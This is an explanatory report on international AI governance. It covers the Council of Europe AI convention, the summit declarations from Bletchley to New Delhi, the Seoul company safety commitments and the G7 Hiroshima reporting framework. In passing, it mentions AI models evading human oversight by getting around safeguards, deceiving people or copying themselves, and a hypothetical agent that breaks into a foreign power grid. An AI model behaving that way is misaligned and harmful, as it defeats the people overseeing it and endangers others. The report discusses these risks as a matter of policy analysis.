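# International agreements on AI safety standards, export controls and incident reporting: what exists and what it covers

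## Kinds of international agreement and the terms they use

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) covers the treaties, declarations, standards, trade controls and laws through which governments try to influence how people outside their own borders build and use AI. Most of it is recent. Governments have endorsed many texts since 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety, but few are legally binding and none limits what a developer may build. Much of the newer work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A small number of companies, mostly American or Chinese, make them.

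### Why states coordinate, and why they hold back

AI developed in one country can harm people in others. A company can train a model in one country, a fraudster in a second can use it to rob people in a third, and the regulator who hears the victims' complaints has no authority over the company or the fraudster. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several continents, uses this cross-border harm as its main argument for joint action.

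Competition is another motive for agreement. A developer that spends months on safety testing falls behind one that skips it, and a government that requires the testing will hear complaints from its own companies that foreign rivals are exempt. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and that developers must improve their models more slowly. The heads of two rivals, OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the commentator Dave Karpf accepted the point about incentives but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

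A government may also mistake another's accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) malfunctions and breaks into a foreign power grid. The grid's operators would see an intrusion from abroad and could not easily tell whether it was deliberate. An agreed communication channel lets the first government explain quickly, although the second might not believe the explanation.

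Governments also have strong reasons to hold back. One is money. According to Karpf, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a potential $30 trillion market, and a government whose companies lead such a market gives up some economic benefit when it agrees to restrain them. Another is military advantage. Amodei warns in his essay that a developer who declines to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers, and defence planners can make the same argument about weapons. Drafters often leave out the military question. The World Internet Conference study omits it, as does the AI convention opened for signature by the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU).

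Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle to checking a rival's promises, because an inspector has to see the work the rival most wants to hide. This is a problem even when a company cooperates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to its internal evidence. It then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, but an inspector from a rival state would probably be shown less.

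### The legal forms

The treaty is the strongest form of international agreement. The rules for treaties come from a 1969 agreement, in force since 1980, which Britain published as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* adds that the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, and extends the term to agreements with international organisations. Titles are a poor guide to whether a document is a treaty, since the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is one and the 1992 Rio Declaration is not. "Convention" usually means a treaty open to many states. A framework convention sets general duties that later protocols can fill in, as the Montreal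 Protocol did for the 1985 convention on the ozone layer.

A political declaration records what governments hope or promise to do. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not intend to create obligations, as the United Nations Treaty Collection notes. The communiqués of the AI summits are political declarations, and the safety promises that companies made alongside them have no more legal force. The contents of a declaration can become binding over time as customary law, which is practice that states follow because they regard it as legally required. Parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights may have become binding in this way. The AI declarations are at most three years old. A memorandum of understanding is a related, less formal kind of instrument that agencies often use for technical cooperation and that needs no ratification.

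An intergovernmental body is a standing organisation with member states, meetings and usually a secretariat. Its founding document determines how far it can bind its members. The United Nations General Assembly, for example, can recommend AI rules but cannot impose them.

Technical standards are written by standards bodies, whose members are often companies and national institutes. A standard specifies how to do or measure something, such as how to document a model's risks, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The EU also has an intermediate arrangement, the harmonised standard. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the EU law that the standard supports.

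Export controls are national laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Many of the listed goods, including advanced AI chips, are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Governments try to align their lists because a buyer refused by one supplier country can go to another, but each government keeps its own statute and licensing office.

Finally, a domestic law can reach foreign companies without any international agreement. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the European market, wherever they are headquartered. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention, it declared that it would meet its duties concerning private companies through the Act, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

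### From negotiation to a treaty in force

Negotiators first settle a text. Under the Vienna Convention, they adopt it by the consent of all the states involved or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote, unless two-thirds vote to use a different rule. They then authenticate it, which makes the wording final.

States then sign the treaty. Some routine agreements provide that signature alone expresses a state's consent to be bound. Large multilateral treaties usually also require ratification, a separate act by which the state gives that consent. Between the two steps, a government can win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. In the United States, approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, which is one reason treaties it has signed can go unratified for decades.

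Until it ratifies a treaty, a signatory's only duty is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. It does not have to pass a law, file a report or change anything its companies do. The United States, for example, signed the Vienna Convention itself in 1970 and has never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

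Ratification by one state is not enough to bring a treaty into force. A treaty enters into force when its own conditions are met or, if it has none, when every negotiating state has consented. Multilateral treaties commonly require a fixed number of ratifications, sometimes from a particular group of states, followed by a waiting period. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires five, at least three of them from the organisation's member states, and then a wait of a little over three months. In October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, and the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, on the Council of Europe's website, calls the convention the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI. The convention is designed to be binding, but more than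 two years after it opened for signature, it did not yet bind anyone.

Lawyers are careful about what they call a state at each stage of joining a treaty. *Article 36*, an online commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention, a treaty about rivers, compares a treaty to a contract and advises against calling a state a "signatory" once it has consented to be bound. The state is then a "contracting state", and it becomes a "party" when the treaty is in force for it.

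A party must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. States outside the treaty have no obligations under it unless they consent. A treaty of this kind places duties on governments, so it normally affects a developer only when a government turns those duties into national law. Most modern treaties include a clause that lets parties withdraw. Where a treaty has no such clause but its nature implies a right to withdraw, the Vienna Convention requires at least twelve months' notice.

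### Four questions for every instrument

To judge how much an instrument matters, it helps to know who has joined it, what it requires, whether it is binding, and who checks compliance, because its legal form alone is not enough to tell.

Which countries join an agreement matters more than how many do. An agreement supported by a hundred governments but not by the United States and China would leave out most frontier AI development.

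The strength of each requirement in an agreement depends on its verb. The Council of Europe's convention sets three quite different levels of duty: a party "shall adopt or maintain" measures to protect human rights, "shall seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" supervised environments for testing AI. Whether an agreement is binding is a separate question from how much it requires, because a treaty can bind its parties to very little and a non-binding declaration may contain demanding commitments.

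Governments tend to be weak at checking whether AI developers follow the rules. The World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Many governments would therefore struggle to confirm that their own developers follow a rule, let alone foreign ones.

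| Form | Whom it binds in law | Who usually checks |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that have ratified it, once it is in force | The parties, through reports and meetings; occasionally inspectors or a court |
| Political declaration | Nobody | Nobody, or a later summit |
| Intergovernmental body | Its members, as far as its founding document provides | Its secretariat or its members |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | Auditors, certification firms or the user itself |
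| Coordinated export controls | Exporters, under each country's own law | National licensing offices and customs |
| Domestic law with foreign reach | Companies that sell or operate in that market | That country's regulators and courts |

### Technical terms that decide who is covered

Rules for AI need some way to identify the systems they apply to, and the most common is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, so regulators can use it to determine whether a rule applies before anyone knows what the model can do. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two such thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros).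 The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule that the government later rescinded, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

Compute is an increasingly weak proxy for capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) acknowledged that some models above a threshold pose little risk and some below it pose a lot, and that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute a given capability requires. Training methods have also changed. Regulators have usually counted the compute used in two stages, pre-training on large amounts of text and the post-training that follows. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training once made up 90 to 99 percent of the total. Developers now also use a lot of compute for generating synthetic data and for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and the rules often leave that compute out.

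A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to raise their thresholds over time or cope with a large number of qualifying models.

A rule set at 10^26 training operations would also have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Each of these took fewer operations than that to train, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported late that year in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

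Agreements can use measures other than compute, though none is as easy to write into law. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute figure, which keeps the definition current but leaves developers unsure whether a new model meets it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict and compress text. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour to an agreed standard. Kaplan (2026), responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pre-training loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models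 learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. They matter to regulators because they are a computer file, so a thief or an employee can move them across a border in hours, even though producing them took months and a large data centre. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Such models are hard to regulate because the developer cannot recall the copies, and there is no later sale at which to demand a licence or a safety check.

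Internal deployment means the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Anthropic's December 2026 charts included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 pointed out that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Companies increasingly use such systems to build their successors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledged that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories, and proposed to publish regular figures and let independent evaluators in. A rule that takes effect at sale or release does not cover a model that its developer keeps in-house, however capable it is. The Council of Europe's convention has this kind of gap because it largely exempts research and development on systems that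 are not yet available for use.

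## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is number 225 in the treaty series of the Council of Europe (2024). A Council of Europe committee negotiated it with the EU and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China did not take part. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and states began signing it in Vilnius on 5 September. The Council of Europe (2024) published the treaty with an explanatory report, which describes the drafters' intentions but is not an authoritative interpretation.

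The convention is intended to make each country apply its existing obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI, not to regulate the technology as such or create new human rights. Its definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The convention has no compute threshold and no separate class for frontier models, so the same articles apply to a program that sorts job applications and to the most capable model in the world.

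### What a party must do

A party must have measures to keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations. It must also have measures that seek to stop people using AI to undermine elections, courts and other democratic institutions. The convention then sets out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The drafters kept these general on purpose. For example, a party must have "adequate" transparency requirements, including for identifying AI-generated content. The drafters suggest labels or watermarks as possible methods.

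Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can be enough. A country with a good data protection law might reasonably conclude that it already complies with the privacy principle. The drafters also accept guidance, court rulings and industry agreements as measures.

The articles on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a welfare office refuses a woman a benefit after a program has scored her application. If the system can significantly affect human rights, the government must ensure that a record exists of how it works and how the office uses it. Where appropriate, she must receive enough of that information to contest the decision, and she must be able to complain to a competent authority. The drafters give human review as an example of a further safeguard. However, each party decides which effects are "significant", and its general duty to provide remedies requires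 no more than its other international obligations already do.

Article 16, on risk management, is the closest the convention comes to a rule on safety testing. A party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must consider how severe and likely the harm is, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. "Where appropriate", they must also require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Article 16 does not specify a test method or a pass mark, and the drafters mention access for independent auditors only as a possibility.

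Each party must also assess whether certain uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium. The party itself decides which uses are incompatible with human rights and whether a ban is the right response, so it can meet this duty by considering a ban and rejecting it.

### Who would check

The parties would do most of the compliance checking themselves. Each must create or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance and ensure it has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. The drafters allow this body to be part of a government department, provided that it is independent enough of the officials it oversees.

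The parties would meet in a Conference of the Parties, though the treaty does not fix how often. Each party would send the Conference a report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it had done about AI in the public and private sectors. The Conference would decide the format of these reports. It could also discuss problems, propose amendments and recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations would not be binding. It would have no inspectors and no power to impose penalties.

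Parties that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method they both accept, so neither can take the other to an international court without its agreement. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

### Article 3 and what it leaves out

How much the convention requires depends mainly on who is using the AI. Article 3 applies the whole convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, so the duties still apply when a city hires a contractor to run its benefits software.

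For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's main duties, in Chapters II to VI, to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this obligation is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and voluntary measures can count. Each party must state its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies, and can amend the declaration at any time.

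Article 3 then excludes or limits three areas:

- **National security.** A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Ordinary policing stays within the treaty unless national security is at stake, and a dual-use system is covered when people use it for other purposes.
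- **National defence.** The convention does not apply to defence at all. The drafters copied this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work altogether.
- **Research and development.** The convention does not cover work on systems that are "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer makes a system available, the drafters expect it to comply in principle, including in how the developer designed and built it.

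### Three declarations on private companies

Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine have declarations on record in the Dutch treaty database on Overheid.nl. They differ in how firmly they commit.

| Party and date | Choice for private companies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 5 September 2024 | Will apply Chapters II to VI | Which Norwegian laws will do so |
| Ukraine, 15 May 2025 | Will take "other appropriate measures" | What the measures are |
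| EU, 15 May 2026 | Will apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act | Private activity other than marketing, supplying or using AI systems in the EU |

Norway's commitment is the broadest because it applies the main duties to private actors without limiting them to particular activities. The EU's is the most detailed and names the law that will implement it, but it covers only companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) adds that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. The EU's ratification therefore changed little or nothing for companies that already follow those laws.

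The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have signed without a declaration, and they can wait until they ratify to make one. It is therefore still undecided whether the convention's main duties will ever apply to the largest American AI companies in the United States.

### A company that trains a frontier model

As with most treaties, a private company training a frontier model in a country where the convention is in force would have duties only if the government imposed them.

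During training, the convention would require very little of the government. The company is acting for itself, so the rules for public authorities do not apply, and the research exclusion covers a model not yet available for use. The government would not have to license the training run, limit its compute or know about it. This would change if the company tested the model in a way that could affect people's rights, for example by letting it screen real job applicants.

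One duty still applies despite the research exclusion. Parties must share relevant information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that emerge in research. Officials who learned that the model was very good at manipulating voters might therefore have to tell other parties. But the treaty does not require the government to make the company report such a finding, so officials might never learn about it.

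Internal deployment is a harder case because the convention does not define "made available for use". If the company's engineers use the finished model for months before its release, a lawyer could argue either that it has been made available or that it is still in development. Even if it has been made available, the treaty would cover the engineers' work only if that work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

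Once the company released the model, the government would have to address its risks. If the government's declaration resembled Norway's, it would need new or existing rules on assessing, documenting and monitoring those risks, with testing before release where appropriate. People whose rights the model violated would need an effective way to complain. If the declaration resembled Ukraine's, the government could choose other measures, possibly including a voluntary industry code.

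The government would describe all this in its report to the Conference of the Parties. If the other parties thought its measures were too weak, they could say so and make recommendations. The treaty would cover a hospital's use of the model, but not use of the same model by the country's armed forces for defence.

### Signatures and ratifications

The Dutch database listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Ten of them, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, signed on the first day. Japan and Canada followed in February 2025. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

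The EU's ratification is the only one on the list. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU's governments approved the decision on 21 April 2026, and the EU ratified on 15 May.

The convention is not in force, and the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified it. France has done neither, because the EU's governments decided that only the EU, and not its member states, should become a party. Some web pages incorrectly report that all three countries have ratified the convention or that it is already in force.

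That decision also makes entry into force harder. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. While EU member states stay out, those three must come from the Council's non-EU members, such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Fifteen of these non-EU members have signed. Even if four more signatories, including three of these fifteen, ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

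EU countries could still join later. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. But the parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus, so any of them could object. If the EU does not get its 27 votes, the Council of the European Union wants the European Commission to propose that member states join alongside the EU.

China, like any other state that did not help negotiate the convention, can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the Council of Europe invites it with the consent of every party.

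### Do the exceptions empty the treaty?

Critics of the convention argue that its exceptions exclude most of the AI activity that matters. Private companies build the frontier models, and a government can choose how far to apply the convention's duties to those companies. Some of the most dangerous uses of AI may be by security agencies and armed forces, which the convention largely or wholly exempts. Much of the important work on a new model happens before release, when the research exclusion applies.

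The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had asked for a broader binding treaty that would address all stakeholders, cover the whole life of an AI system and include mechanisms to ensure that states implement it. It still "warmly" welcomed the finished draft. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova attributes the way the treaty covers public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

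The drafters answer that a looser treaty can include more countries. They justify the flexible duties by pointing to differences between the negotiating states' legal systems. They make the point about membership most directly when explaining a clause for federal states, which they included to enable "the largest possible number of States" to join. Under that clause, the United States could accept the duties for its federal government and only encourage its states to act on matters they control. The drafters also expect countries that begin with lighter measures for companies to develop them over time. The parties could also add stricter agreements later.

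The convention could make a real difference to government uses of AI, because the full set of duties applies when a government office uses a program to decide on benefits, visas or bail. The critics have a much stronger case on frontier development. In the example above, a government could comply with the treaty without placing any binding rules on how the company trains its model.

The drafters' strategy has not yet achieved its own aim either. It persuaded the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan to sign the convention, but none of them had ratified it two years later. Even if they do, the convention's flexibility would let a government that wanted to protect its AI companies choose "other appropriate measures" and rely heavily on promises the companies had already made.

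## Summit declarations and company safety commitments

While the Council of Europe was negotiating its convention, Britain began a series of AI summits. These have produced declarations by governments and safety promises by companies, none of them legally binding. The first two summits dealt with frontier models much more directly than the convention does. The later ones moved on to access, skills and economic growth.

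| Summit | Endorsers | United States and China | Severe risks named | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Both | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Shared research, national policies and another meeting |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | United States only | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Work on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
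| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | China only | None | Action on inequality and capacity-building |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Both | None | Voluntary sharing of tools, skills and examples |

### Bletchley and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. People might misuse a model deliberately, or a model might act against its developers' intentions in ways they could not control. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration.

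The governments' promises were much weaker than their warning. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "risk-based policies", while accepting that these might differ between countries. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. Their most definite commitment was to meet again in 2024, and none of them undertook to require any of these measures by law.

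The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 produced three documents. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces them. Leaders from ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, so the agenda was already widening beyond safety. They attached a statement of intent on safety science, which led to the Network of government testing bodies. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China did not sign any of the three documents.

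The ministers' statement is still the most specific of the summit texts on severe risk. It identifies two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might meaningfully help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless the developer took adequate precautions.

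The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the ministers' agreement as one "to develop shared risk thresholds". The text they signed stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement contained no thresholds.

The ministers also left a gap on internal deployment. They recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes models that a company uses only internally.

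### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, and its statement was titled "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories. It reported that the statement focused on safety and security, but also called for urgent action on inequality and for help to developing countries in building their own capacity.

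The United Kingdom, which had started the summits, and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, refused to sign the statement. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The American refusal was part of a wider opposition to global governance of AI.

The United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the Paris declaration, endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China and Russia. India organised the summit around seven themes, and most of the text concerns access to computing, skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and the spread of useful applications. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear. The closest passage recognises the importance of "security in AI systems" and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and notes that a deeper understanding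 of "potential security aspects" remains important.

The New Delhi text also requires almost nothing of those who endorsed it. They "take note of" a charter on wider access to AI resources, which the text calls "voluntary and non-binding", and of a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another. They recognise the development of a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. Endorsing the text does not oblige a government to take part in any of these projects.

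India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Published totals differ because governments kept joining after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 on 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89. The ministry's list is undated but must be later than 24 February because it includes a 92nd endorser, Colombia.

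The larger membership does not fully explain the change of subject. Most of the 90 countries have no frontier developer, and for them the price of computing or the shortage of trained staff is a more immediate problem than a laboratory's safety tests. But 26 of the 28 countries represented at Bletchley also endorsed the New Delhi text (Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list). These governments had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 and, little more than two years later, endorsed a summit text that left it out, though they may still have been worried about it.

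Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". This returns safety to the agenda, but with more emphasis on how people use AI than on how companies develop it. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is leading the preparations.

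The Swiss government wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the 2027 Geneva summit, according to *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026). The document does not mention a treaty or a return to the thresholds. It puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, Swissinfo reports.

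### What companies promised at Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents, contains the full text.

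In February 2025, British officials added four companies to the signatories of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. Three of China's leading developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are not on the list.

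Each company committed to publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and explain what the company would do if a model reached a threshold.

Suppose a company sets a threshold that its model must never be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. It would test for that ability before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If the model had the ability, the company would add protections, such as filters on its answers and tighter security around its weights. It would continue only if it judged the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If no protections could reduce the risk that far, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

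As written, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments go further than any declaration by governments. They cover training as well as release, and they include the security of unreleased model weights. But each company chooses its own risk thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but none of them has a veto. It can also withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, although it should then share more with trusted actors.

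On a literal reading, a company could also give up the promise to stop and remain within the commitments, as long as it published its reasons. The preamble allows a company's approach to the commitments, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve on that condition, and the promise to stop is in paragraph IV.

### Which companies complied

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The other eight signatories were IBM, Samsung, Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese companies. Of these, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety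 Policies*, a list from earlier in 2025, has the same twelve names, so the other eight do not seem to have been just a few weeks late.

METR's count of published frameworks does not measure their quality or whether companies follow them. A company that set its thresholds too high for any model to reach would be counted the same as one that set them carefully.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had applied regardless of what its rivals did. In November, The Next Web reported on a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers cited the dropped commitments among their reasons.

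Anthropic has a serious argument that a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. Amodei later cited the same competitive pressure when he called for developers generally to slow down. But the argument applies equally to the Seoul commitments, in which each signatory promised to stop if its own model was too dangerous, with no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. If a developer that has made safety central to its public identity will not keep such a promise, it is hard to be confident that the other nineteen signatories would.

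### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 started a parallel effort at its May 2023 summit in Hiroshima. Its leaders issued guiding principles and a code of conduct on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, according to the timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The code lists 11 voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content and working on technical standards.

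In March 2024 the G7's ministers agreed to develop a way to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD designed one and launched it in February 2025. Organisations answer 39 questions in seven sections, on matters such as how they test for risk and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Participants had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China met none of these conditions, and no Chinese company has filed.

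*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 reports and draws on a survey of people in the AI field and interviews with some of those involved. It found that flexible questions attracted a wide range of organisations but made their answers hard to compare. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Several organisations marked some questions "not applicable". The review also describes interviews by University of Tokyo researchers with 11 participants, which revealed objections to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

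The OECD launched a revised version on 28 May 2026. It is simpler, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and has different questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that use them. In its announcement, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form. By 19 November, only about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's public list. The OECD accepts reports at any time, though, and its 1 September target was only for inclusion in its next review.

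The list shows 35 reports filed in 2026, up from 25 in 2025. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere have filed under the new version. Mistral pledged to file but has not, and Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not appear by name in either year. The other filers include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. A school's report on how it supervises its chatbots can be useful, but it adds nothing to what outsiders know about frontier development. The growing total is therefore a poor measure of the code's effect on the companies it was written for.

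No official checks the answers that organisations give in their reports, and the OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them. The OECD can remove an organisation from the web page that recognises participants, for reasons that include inaccurate information and conduct out of line with the organisation's own report. But it would probably need a journalist, a researcher or an insider to reveal the problem.

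Political support for the process has been uneven. The G7's digital ministers welcomed the revised framework in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. AI safety was also on their agenda, according to the UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026). Less than three weeks later, the G7 leaders met at Évian in France, with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral as guests at a working lunch. The leaders adopted nine declarations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of them mentions the Hiroshima Process. The AI discussions concentrated on child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

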